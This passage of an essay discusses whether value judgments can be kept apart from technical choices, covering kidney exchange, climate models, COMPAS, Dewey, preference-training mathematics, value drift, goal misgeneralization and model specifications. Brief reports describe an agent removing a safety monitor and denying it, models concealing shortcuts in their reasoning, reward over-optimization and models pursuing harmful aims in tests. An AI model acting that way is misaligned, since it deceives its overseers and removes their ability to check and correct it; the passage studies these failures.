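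The loop is now better. The engineers' beliefs and the committee's goal are the same in both calculations, but reducing the uncertainty to a single number gives patient 1 a chance of a transplant and takes that chance away from patients 3 and 4. Software that accepts a range of possible rates would avoid this particular problem.

### Values in climate models

The debate over climate models asks whether values can influence probabilities even when scientists report their uncertainty carefully. Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that they can, and Winsberg developed the argument two years later. It has roughly these steps:

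1. Climate scientists estimate how uncertain a prediction is partly by looking at how well their models perform and how much they disagree.
2. The models' performance depends on what their builders worked hardest to get right over several decades.
3. Some of those priorities reflected what people cared about. For example, modellers often put more effort into predicting temperature than rainfall.
4. The models are so large, and so many people have worked on them, that nobody can now identify and remove the influence of each decision.
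5. The resulting probabilities therefore depend partly on values.

If this is right, Jeffrey's proposal doesn't keep values out, because values have already affected the probabilities scientists report. Wendy Parker replied in 2014 that modellers often have more mundane reasons for their priorities. They may work on a process because they have good data on it, or because it is easy to add to the existing code. She also argued that climate scientists usually don't know enough to justify precise probabilities. If they report broad ranges instead, different priorities may well lead to the same report.

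Parker and Winsberg later narrowed their disagreement in a joint 2018 paper. They argued that the values behind modelling priorities can influence what scientists conclude from evidence, and that correcting for this is often infeasible. But they didn't think this influence was especially likely to produce wishful thinking. A team that cares a great deal about temperature tries to predict it accurately rather than predict the temperature it would like.

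That distinction matters for kidney exchange too. FutureMatch grouped patients by blood type when it estimated how useful they might be to the exchange later. The estimates describe some patients better than others, and a committee couldn't tell which patients those are from a wider margin of error on the final number. This doesn't mean FutureMatch's designers wanted highly sensitized patients to lose out.

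### The cost of errors in machine learning

Philosophers have since applied inductive risk to machine learning, where programs learn to make predictions from data. Koray Karaca (2021) examined programs that sort cases into two groups, such as patients with and without cancer. Such a program can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. If both errors count as equally bad, it should flag a patient whose chance of cancer is above 50%. If a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10% under the formula from Rudner's argument.

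Engineers can also build the severity of each kind of error into training, so that it affects what the program learns as well as where it draws the line. Karaca argued that the data can't determine how severe an error is, so the people who build the program have to make value judgments. Leaving severity out is also a value judgment, since it in effect treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. A defender of the separation claim can accept all of this and ask a committee to set the severity of each error in the specification. That is a good response when people know which errors can occur and can agree on how bad each one is.

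Separating value judgments from optimization choices gets harder when a system has to satisfy several standards at once. Biddle examined COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In a made-up example of how standards can conflict, two groups each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 will reoffend in group A and 20 in group B. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. But it also wrongly flags 40% of the people in group A who won't reoffend, compared with 10% in group B.

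| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future reoffenders flagged | 30 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Share of others wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

The program is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable measures, but a person in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. As long as reoffending rates differ and the program makes errors, engineers can't make all three measures equal, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Biddle also pointed out that developers have to decide what counts as reoffending. They often use new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

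Gabbrielle Johnson argues that disputes over fairness in these programs are new versions of the older argument about inductive risk. She holds that designing a program requires value judgments, although people often assume that values enter only through biased data or through the way a court uses a prediction.

Rune Nyrup (2022) argues that making value judgments public helps less than one might hope. Developers can disclose afterwards that they used arrests to measure reoffending, and outsiders can object. Judgments about error are harder to disclose afterwards because there are so many of them, so outsiders may need to influence the system during its design. Even that may not be enough when a program finds a way to score well that its designers never intended, like the one that learned to ride a bicycle in circles, because nobody can disclose a trade-off that nobody has foreseen. Iason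 Gabriel has similarly argued that the technical and moral parts of aligning AI with human values depend on each other.

### Dewey on ends that change

Some people respond to surprises like these by changing the goal, which according to Dewey is what sensible people do all the time. In *Aims in Education* (Dewey, 1916), he wrote that an aim starts as "a mere tentative sketch", which people revise when acting on it reveals conditions they had overlooked. If an outside authority fixes the aim in advance, the people carrying it out have "nothing but a mechanical choice of means", and when things go wrong they tend to blame circumstances instead of asking whether the aim was reasonable.

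*Human Nature and Conduct* also distinguishes wanting something from having an aim. People had long dreamed of flying, but in Dewey's view the dream became an aim only when they studied how birds stay up and worked out what they would have to build. "Help as many kidney patients as possible" is closer to a wish, and becomes an aim when a committee knows what kinds of exchange are possible and what each would require.

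Dewey argues that people shouldn't treat an end as final before they have examined the means, because the value of an end depends partly on what it takes to reach it and on what happens afterwards. People learn about both while they examine the means, and what they learn can rationally change what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, she has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is waiting on the other side. She decides she doesn't want to go to the lake after all.

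A critic can object that her real goals never changed. She wanted to enjoy herself and stay safe, the lake seemed a good way to do that, and then she learned that it wasn't. On this view, Dewey confuses a goal with a plan for reaching it. A committee could avoid the problem, the critic would say, by writing down its deeper goals and leaving the plans to engineers.

Dewey accepted that people have to take some values for granted whenever they deliberate. But he thought they often can't say how much each value should count until they see the actual options. In another example from the encyclopedia, a man who usually cares more about price and durability than style is buying a suit for job interviews. How much style should count depends on what he needs this suit for and which suits are available, so he can't choose by his usual priorities alone.

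This part of Dewey's argument seems hard for the critic to answer. A committee can say in advance that it cares about both the total number of transplants and the chances of highly sensitized patients. But on real UNOS data, the price of fairness, meaning the share of matches lost by prioritizing those patients, ranged from zero in about half of the runs to a third in the worst one. A committee might reasonably accept no loss and reject a loss of a third, but it could easily fail to say so if nobody had shown it the range.

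Flexible goals also carry risks. If engineers report that a fairness guarantee is hard to compute, a committee may persuade itself that it never wanted one. Patients benefit from a stated goal that they can hold the exchange to, especially when the people who run the exchange could also revise the goal. Dewey's argument supports going back to the committee with results, but it doesn't show that anyone should be free to change the goal during a match run.

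### Informed neutrality

*Ethics and Market Design* (Li, 2017) proposes a division of labour that takes several of these objections into account. Market designers are economists who write the rules for systems such as auctions, school admissions and kidney exchanges. Li thinks they should not try to settle fundamental ethical questions, because they have no special expertise in ethics and philosophers may never agree on the answers.

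Li begins with a model that he calls too simple. Let $D$ be the set of possible designs and $C$ the set of possible consequences. Designers study the function $f$ that maps each design to its consequence. Ethicists, policymakers and the people affected supply a function $v$ that measures how good each consequence is. This is close to the separation claim, and Li gives a good argument for it. Some moral disagreements turn out to be about facts. For example, a person may oppose a market in kidneys because they expect only poor people to sell, and may reconsider if that prediction turns out to be wrong.

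The model is too simple because designers can't study every possible design and have to decide which ones are worth examining. If they don't choose their standards openly, they tend to fall back on familiar ones, such as maximizing revenue or the total benefit. Li therefore adds a middle step:

$$f: D \to C, \qquad g: D \times C \to I, \qquad v: I \to J.$$

Here $I$ is a set of *intermediate judgments*, such as whether a design is fair in a particular sense, protects privacy or leaves donors free to back out of a chain. $J$ is the set of overall judgments about whether to adopt a design. Designers study $f$ and $g$ and leave $v$ to others. Li calls this *informed neutrality*. Designers learn enough about each reasonable ethical view to measure what matters under that view, without deciding which view is correct.

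In an exchange with tied matches, a designer following this approach would explain whom leximin and the Nash rule each favour, and what chance each patient would have under either, without declaring one lottery the fairest. The designer could also tell a committee when its demands can't all be met. Li's example is a school system that must meet two conditions: no change could help one student without hurting another, and no student loses a place at a preferred school to someone with lower priority there. No system can always meet both, so nobody can have a duty to provide one that does.

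Li ends with an imagined conversation in which a policymaker called Solomon asks for help designing an auction with two bidders. Solomon first says he cares about revenue and efficiency. One adviser proposes a rule under which bidder A would have to bid \$110 to beat bidder B's \$100, and Solomon objects that this seems unfair. The other adviser explains that the rule treats the bidders unequally but makes their expected benefits more equal, and asks which kind of fairness he means. Solomon then mentions for the first time that bidder A needs the item for a device to treat a chronic illness. He later brings up privacy too.

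Li uses the conversation to show how informed neutrality works in practice, but the conversation also supports Dewey. Solomon arrived without a complete specification and found out what he cared about by reacting to proposals. The adviser who helped him most let him choose his own values, but chose which kinds of fairness to describe. If that adviser had left one out, Solomon might never have thought to ask for it.

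## How training settings change whose preferences a language model follows

A kidney exchange can write its goal as a table of points, but nobody can write a table that scores every possible answer to every question. Companies that train language models instead ask people to compare answers, then fit a formula to those people's choices. Several settings in the training that uses these comparisons affect whose preferences the model ends up following. The separation claim, however, treats the comparisons as part of the specification, because they record what people want, and the training as purely technical.

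### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training usually starts with a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. This earlier version is the *reference model*. The rest of the process has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Engineers fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score that explains those choices as well as possible.
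3. Engineers train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, set out the mathematics. The second step uses the Bradley-Terry model, which also produced the survey weights for kidney patients. If $r(a)$ is the reward of answer $a$, then

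$$\text{probability that a person picks } a \text{ over } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time.

The third step looks for the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the reference model's probability of giving answer $a$. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and has nothing to do with the extra weight $\beta$ for highly sensitized patients.

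At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that $r(a) - \beta\log\big(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)$ has to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\,r(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a user asks a medical question. The reference model refuses to answer 90% of the time and answers directly 10% of the time. Raters prefer the direct answer in 73% of comparisons, so the refusal gets a reward of 0 and the direct answer a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the direct answer's new probability is

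$$\frac{0.1 \times e^{1}}{0.9 \times e^{0} + 0.1 \times e^{1}} \approx 23\%.$$

| Penalty $\beta$ | Refusal | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Every row uses the same raters and the same choices. The model mostly follows the people who wrote the examples for its earlier training when the penalty is high. With a very low penalty, it follows the majority of raters almost completely, even though 27% of the raters' choices went against the majority.

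Multiplying every reward by four has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. In a kidney exchange, by contrast, multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the best match.

### Does the penalty belong to the goal or the means?

Barla and colleagues write that $\beta$ should be high if it is important for the trained model to stay close to the reference model and keep its useful properties. On this reading, $\beta$ is part of the goal. Raters who compare answers for helpfulness may never see a case that tests whether the model still gets historical dates right, so someone has to decide how much of its earlier behaviour is worth keeping.

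The penalty can also protect against errors in the reward model. Because engineers fit the reward model to a limited number of comparisons, it overrates some answers, and a language model trained hard enough on its scores will tend to produce them. The scores then keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization. In an example from Barla and colleagues, one answer has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but the estimate is much less certain. The other answer would be the more sensible choice, but the standard methods ignore the uncertainty. A high $\beta$ limits the damage by keeping the model close to the answers it would have given without this training. Here $\beta$ is a means of limiting the effect of reward model errors, and engineers could lower it if they had better data.

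One way to tell these purposes apart is to ask whether anyone would still want the penalty if the reward model were perfect. A committee would keep it if they valued the earlier behaviour for its own sake, and drop it if they were only worried about errors. When $\beta$ serves both purposes, an engineer who raises it because the comparisons are noisy also brings back some of the refusals. Barla and colleagues propose handling uncertainty separately, by training several models on different parts of the data and favouring answers on which they agree. The committee could then set $\beta$ according to how much the earlier behaviour matters.

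Either way, $\beta$ fails the neutrality test because it changes each user's chance of getting the answer they would prefer. Moving it into the specification wouldn't help much by itself, because a committee couldn't choose its value in the abstract, just as it couldn't choose the extra weight for highly sensitized patients. With $\beta = 0.25$, the trained model gives the direct answer 86% of the time if the reference model gave it 10% of the time, but only 36% if the reference model gave it 1%. The committee would do better to state how often it wants direct answers and let engineers find a suitable $\beta$. Even then, a single $\beta$ usually applies to every prompt, so it can't meet a separate target for each kind of question.

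### Many raters, one reward

The Bradley-Terry formula treats all raters as if they shared one set of rewards and differed only by chance. When their preferences do differ, the reward model describes what *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls a "mythical" representative user.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 how such a reward model handles disagreement. If engineers draw the two answers in each comparison independently, the fitted rewards rank the answers by *Borda score*, the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. Ranking candidates this way is an old voting rule, so fitting one reward model to many people amounts to holding an election among answers. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the trained model gives only the winning answer.

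A made-up example shows how a technical detail can decide which answer wins. Of 100 raters, 60 rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Raters always pick the answer they prefer, and every pair of answers comes up equally often.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
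| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins, but if the engineers had collected only comparisons of A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. Including C, which is nobody's first choice, changes the winner from the majority's favourite to the minority's.

It isn't obvious which result is better. If the 60 raters like B almost as much as A, B is a good compromise. If they can barely stand B, A probably does more good overall. The comparisons are the same in both cases, because they record which answer people picked but not how strongly they preferred it.

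### How far average welfare can fall short

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this missing information can cost. In their model, each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer, and the aim is a high average utility. Each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which a number $s$ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them:

$$\text{probability of picking } a \text{ over } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(u(a)-u(b))}}.$$

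If people pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the rest get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. With $s = 4.6$, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks B 61% of the time. Each answer wins about half of all comparisons, so the data don't favor either, even though the average utility is 0.19 for A and only 0.08 for B. This happens because the first group has ten times as much at stake per person, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split.

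Gölz and colleagues used a population like this to prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

however many users take part. For $s = 4.6$ this is about 2.34. Asking each person for several comparisons might help, since a method could then look for patterns in individual choices, but the limit still holds for many well-regarded voting rules.

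*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, without using a reward model. In the example with 100 raters, it always gives answer A, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so adding C makes no difference.

Methods based on a reward model do worse. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, their distortion at $s = 4.6$ is somewhere between 2.34 and 5.5. With a penalty, it can grow exponentially as $s$ rises. The proof relies on a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the reference model gives. The following numbers are made up to fit its outline:

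| Answer | Utility for 96% of users | Utility for 4% of users | Average utility | Share of comparisons won against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

The reference model almost never gives answer Z, and the penalty keeps the trained model from giving it, so the choice is between X and Y. About 70% of users prefer X to Y. But if nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model learns mainly how X and Y each do against Z. Y does slightly better against Z because the small minority strongly prefers it, so the trained model gives Y and users lose about 80% of the utility X would have provided.

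In this example, the goal is always high average utility, but whether the model serves 96% of users or 4% depends on the combination of answers compared, reference model and training method. These results are worst cases rather than measurements, so they don't show that real models are anywhere near this bad. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of reward-based methods is when the compared answers come from the reference model itself.

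A high average utility can hide a group that does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this by letting the model give different answers to different users. If half of users want one answer and half want another, giving everyone the same mix of the two yields an average utility of 0.5, whatever the mix, while giving each user the answer they want yields 1. The method gives every group on a list the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, even when the groups overlap.

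They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93% of the utility that the best single mix for its members would have provided, rather than the roughly 78% it got under Nash learning. The method requires a list of groups before training starts, and more data when the smallest group is very small. Choosing which groups to list is a value judgment that a committee can make in advance, so this result gives some support to the claim that value judgments can be separated from optimization choices.

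### Where a model's stances come from

In theory, engineers can also choose between training algorithms without changing the outcome. The standard algorithm for the third step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works with a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for the best solution to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities,

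$$r(a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so engineers can train directly on the comparisons without a reward model. Both methods have the same best solution, and Gölz and colleagues treat them as equivalent.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that four open language models expressed during training. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used 550 questions on eleven topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and generated five answers to each. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and found 92% agreement.

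Supervised fine-tuning had large effects, often very early in training. These effects differed between two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains exercises that an older OpenAI model generated. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, while training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point and raised the share of supportive answers by 15.

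The datasets had similar leanings. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and most of the neutral examples the researchers examined closely were refusals. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Developers mainly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the models picked up these stances without anyone having to choose them.

The researchers next tested preference training. Besides PPO and DPO, they tried simple preference optimization (SimPO), which uses no reference model and largely stops adjusting once the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. They report "minimal to no value drift" with all three algorithms on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. This is good evidence that value judgments can be separated from the choice of algorithm, because if all three leave a model's stances roughly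 unchanged, engineers can choose among them for speed or cost.

Training on UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers on climate action by 27 points with SimPO, 20 with PPO and 1 with DPO. Stances usually changed little, however, because the algorithms had little disagreement about values to learn from. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in style or length.

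In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check five public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. In four of the five, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs. They then built a smaller dataset, partly by filtering out pairs with inconsistent preferences, and models trained on it did better on standard benchmarks. For mathematics or code, such filtering probably just removes errors. On a contested question, though, it can't distinguish a careless rater from one with unusual values, so it may remove a minority's preferences before training begins.

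### When the data contrast values

Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a clear conflict of values to find out whether the algorithms or the data had kept the stances stable. They had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer was always preferred in the other.

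The algorithms now diverged. The table gives results for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat, in percentage points.

| Topic | Preferred answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Supporting | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Opposing | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Supporting | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Opposing | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action | Supporting | +5 | +44 | +24 |
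| Climate action | Opposing | +4 | +57 | +2 |

Each number is the change in the share of answers that took the preferred stance. A committee that supplied these comparisons to get a model that supports abortion rights would have got a large shift with DPO, about half as much with SimPO and none with PPO. On these topics, SimPO moved the model towards support when the data favoured support, but hardly moved it towards opposition when the data favoured opposition.

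Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small shifts to its penalty for moving away from the reference model, and found that a lower penalty allowed more movement. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because they set its weight $\beta$ to 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. If the rewards were on similar scales, the formula for the optimal policy would let PPO move further than DPO. The comparisons were also deliberately one-sided, which should have produced a large reward for the preferred stance.

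A more likely reason is that PPO was still far from its best solution when training ended. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, was twenty times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. In theory, the learning rate affects how quickly a model reaches the best solution but not what that solution is. When the number of training steps is limited, though, it can affect how close the model gets. The researchers followed recommended settings from earlier work, as most engineers would, and those settings may account for much of the difference between the algorithms.

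The effect of $\beta$ on DPO is also unclear. Bhatia and colleagues write that smaller values kept the model closer to the reference model, but the formula implies the opposite for a fully trained model. Either their description is wrong or the runs again ended too early for the formula to apply.

The order of the algorithms may also depend on the starting model. In models first trained on Alpaca, preference training that favored answers opposing immigration raised opposition by 37 points with PPO and 26 with DPO. The paper lists the same shifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model, which is probably a copying error, so this result may come from only one of them. Even so, it is a reason not to conclude that PPO always preserves a model's stances or that DPO always follows the raters.

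The experiments show that the same comparisons can lead to very different stances, depending on settings that few people would think of as value judgments. The algorithms looked most interchangeable on data that contained hardly any preference about values. When the data did contain one, the choice of algorithm and its settings affected how far the model followed it.

Training that acts on a model's written reasoning can also change what the model reveals there. The Gemini 4 Argon safety card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that in a small Google run of this kind, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was not part of any production model.

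## Why one written specification can yield different AI behaviour

Training can produce AI systems that behave differently even when everyone agrees on the written goal and the training settings stay the same. One cause is *underspecification*, where many possible models fit the training data equally well but behave differently in other situations. Another is *goal misgeneralization*, where the training signal is correct but the system learns to pursue something else that correlated with the intended goal during training.

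### Different models that fit the same data

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to the first problem in 2020, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. At the start, each infected person infects $b$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average, so the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

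$$b - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Early case counts reveal this rate but not $b$ and $D$ separately. Suppose the rate is 0.1. One model has $b = 0.3$ and $D = 5$, another has $b = 0.15$ and $D = 20$, and both fit the early data. The share of the population infected at the peak is

$$1 - \frac{1+\ln(bD)}{bD},$$

which is 6% in the first model and 30% in the second. A hospital that chose its model by how well it fitted the early cases could end up planning for either.

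Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers, so this can happen more easily with them. D'Amour and colleagues trained several networks to detect eye disease in photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. The networks' accuracy was about the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A choice that seems purely technical could therefore affect which patients get a wrong diagnosis.

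This is similar to a tie among kidney matches, but there, each tied match comes with a list of the patients it would treat. A trained model consists of up to billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how it will handle a new camera. Engineers can train ten models and compare them, but only in situations they think to test.

A lottery doesn't help much here either, because nobody knows whom each of the ten models would harm. Once someone discovers the camera problem, the committee can require equal accuracy on every camera, but the specification's other gaps will remain until someone finds them.

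### A correct signal and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) is the standard account of the second problem. In one of its experiments, a program moved around a simulated landscape, earning points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and losing points for visiting them in the wrong order. During training, it shared the landscape with an expert player that knew the order, and it learned to follow that player. The researchers then replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The program followed that player too and kept losing points.

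The reward was correct throughout, but "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other player" led to the same behaviour in training, so the program couldn't learn the difference from the reward. The researchers found something similar in Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. They showed it examples of algebra problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before working out the answer. When they then gave it an expression with no unknowns to evaluate, it still asked a pointless question first.

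An underspecified eye-disease model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar images. The sphere program still navigated well, but for the wrong purpose. This kind of failure would be more worrying in a more capable system.

It is harder to say how often this happens in current models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, cites tests from 2025 in which leading models, given tools and some independence, pursued harmful aims far more often than ordinary evaluations suggested.

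These are clear cases of models doing what their developers didn't want, but they don't show why. An agent that removes a monitor may have learned that only finishing the task matters, even though its training signal was correct. Or its training may have mistakenly rewarded removing obstacles. Shah and colleagues could tell these explanations apart because they knew the reward for every step. Outsiders rarely know that about a commercial model, so the evidence that current models break written rules is stronger than the evidence that goal misgeneralization is the reason.

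### Testing written specifications

Several AI companies now publish long documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but that this behaviour may not always live up to it. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write such documents.

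OpenAI has measured how well its models follow an earlier version of the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test conversations covering 225 clauses. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. An answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
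| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models mostly scored higher, though part of the gain may reflect changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained the older ones. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, so its score may have been raised by applying the same interpretation of the Spec in both roles. The test conversations were simple and everyday, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

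Even with the full text of the Spec, the grader sometimes needed a person's reading of it. For each conversation, the grader also got a short note explaining what compliance meant there. Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec should be enough in theory, but that adding the notes made the grading more accurate. In one test, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from. According to the note, anything other than one haiku breaks the rules. Without the note, a reader could reasonably think that three haiku would serve the developer's purpose just as well.

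*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of twelve leading models in more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between principles, which everyday conversations rarely do. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models' answers differed sharply. The researchers traced the problems to principles that contradicted each other, rules too coarse to separate better answers from worse ones, and wording open to different interpretations.

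A manager might ask for a cheerful message to staff a week before layoffs that the company hasn't announced. One model might write it because it should be helpful, another might refuse because the message would mislead people, and a third might write something vague. Principles in the same specification could support each response.

Developers can use disagreement between models to find gaps in a specification without listing every possible model. This method will miss gaps that all twelve models fill the same way, which is quite possible if they learned from similar data. Some of the disagreement may also come from companies wanting different things, since the models belonged to different families. The researchers recommend clarifying the specification wherever models disagree most. That is sensible, but it means people make some of the value judgments only after seeing what training produced.

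### Judgment where instructions run out

OpenAI took a different approach to gaps when it revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values the Model Spec now follows: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command still determines whose instructions take priority, and OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Constantin, most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

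*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on what this judgment involves. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody foresaw, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes decisions away from people. If a user asks for help sending an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI wants models to approach instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including those in the Spec, in the same way.

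Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to a meeting, and the cheapest flight lands after the meeting ends. The agent should ask the user what to do. If it can't reach the user and the last seats are selling out, the Spec's values conflict, and what the agent does depends on how training taught it to weigh them. The decision is urgent, as it is with a donated heart that can't wait for a committee, but in this case nobody has written down a default.

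Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This criticism seems fair, because two models trained on the same text are most likely to differ in hard cases. More rules might not help much, though, since the stress tests revealed contradictions in specifications that already had many. Giving reasons may work better. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document that does this by explaining the company's intentions and the reasons for them. OpenAI is trying new training methods to teach its values and has promised to share the results. It acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

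A company that asks a model to use judgment openly leaves some value judgments to whatever training produces. But it can't list those judgments in advance, so nobody can review them the way a transplant committee can review a table of points.

### How much error is too much?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks how close a trained system's goal has to be to the intended one. Let $f(x)$ be how good people consider a state of the world $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $g(x)$ be the score that the trained system maximizes. In the simplest version, there are $n$ possible states, and training guarantees that $f$ and $g$ differ in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of them. The paper calls $g$ *catastrophic* if optimizing it more and more strongly always drives the expected value of $f$ down to its lowest possible level.

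If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic $g$ can pass the test exactly when

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{n}.$$

The proof is short. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1/n$, the two functions can't differ in even one state, so $g$ is exactly what people want. Otherwise, $g$ can match $f$ everywhere except in the worst state, and give that state a perfect score of 1. If people consider $m$ states perfect and score states using at least three different values, the threshold rises to $(m+1)/n$, because a catastrophic $g$ must then also get every perfect state wrong.

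Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. The trains crash if both turn.

| Switches | Value to people | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
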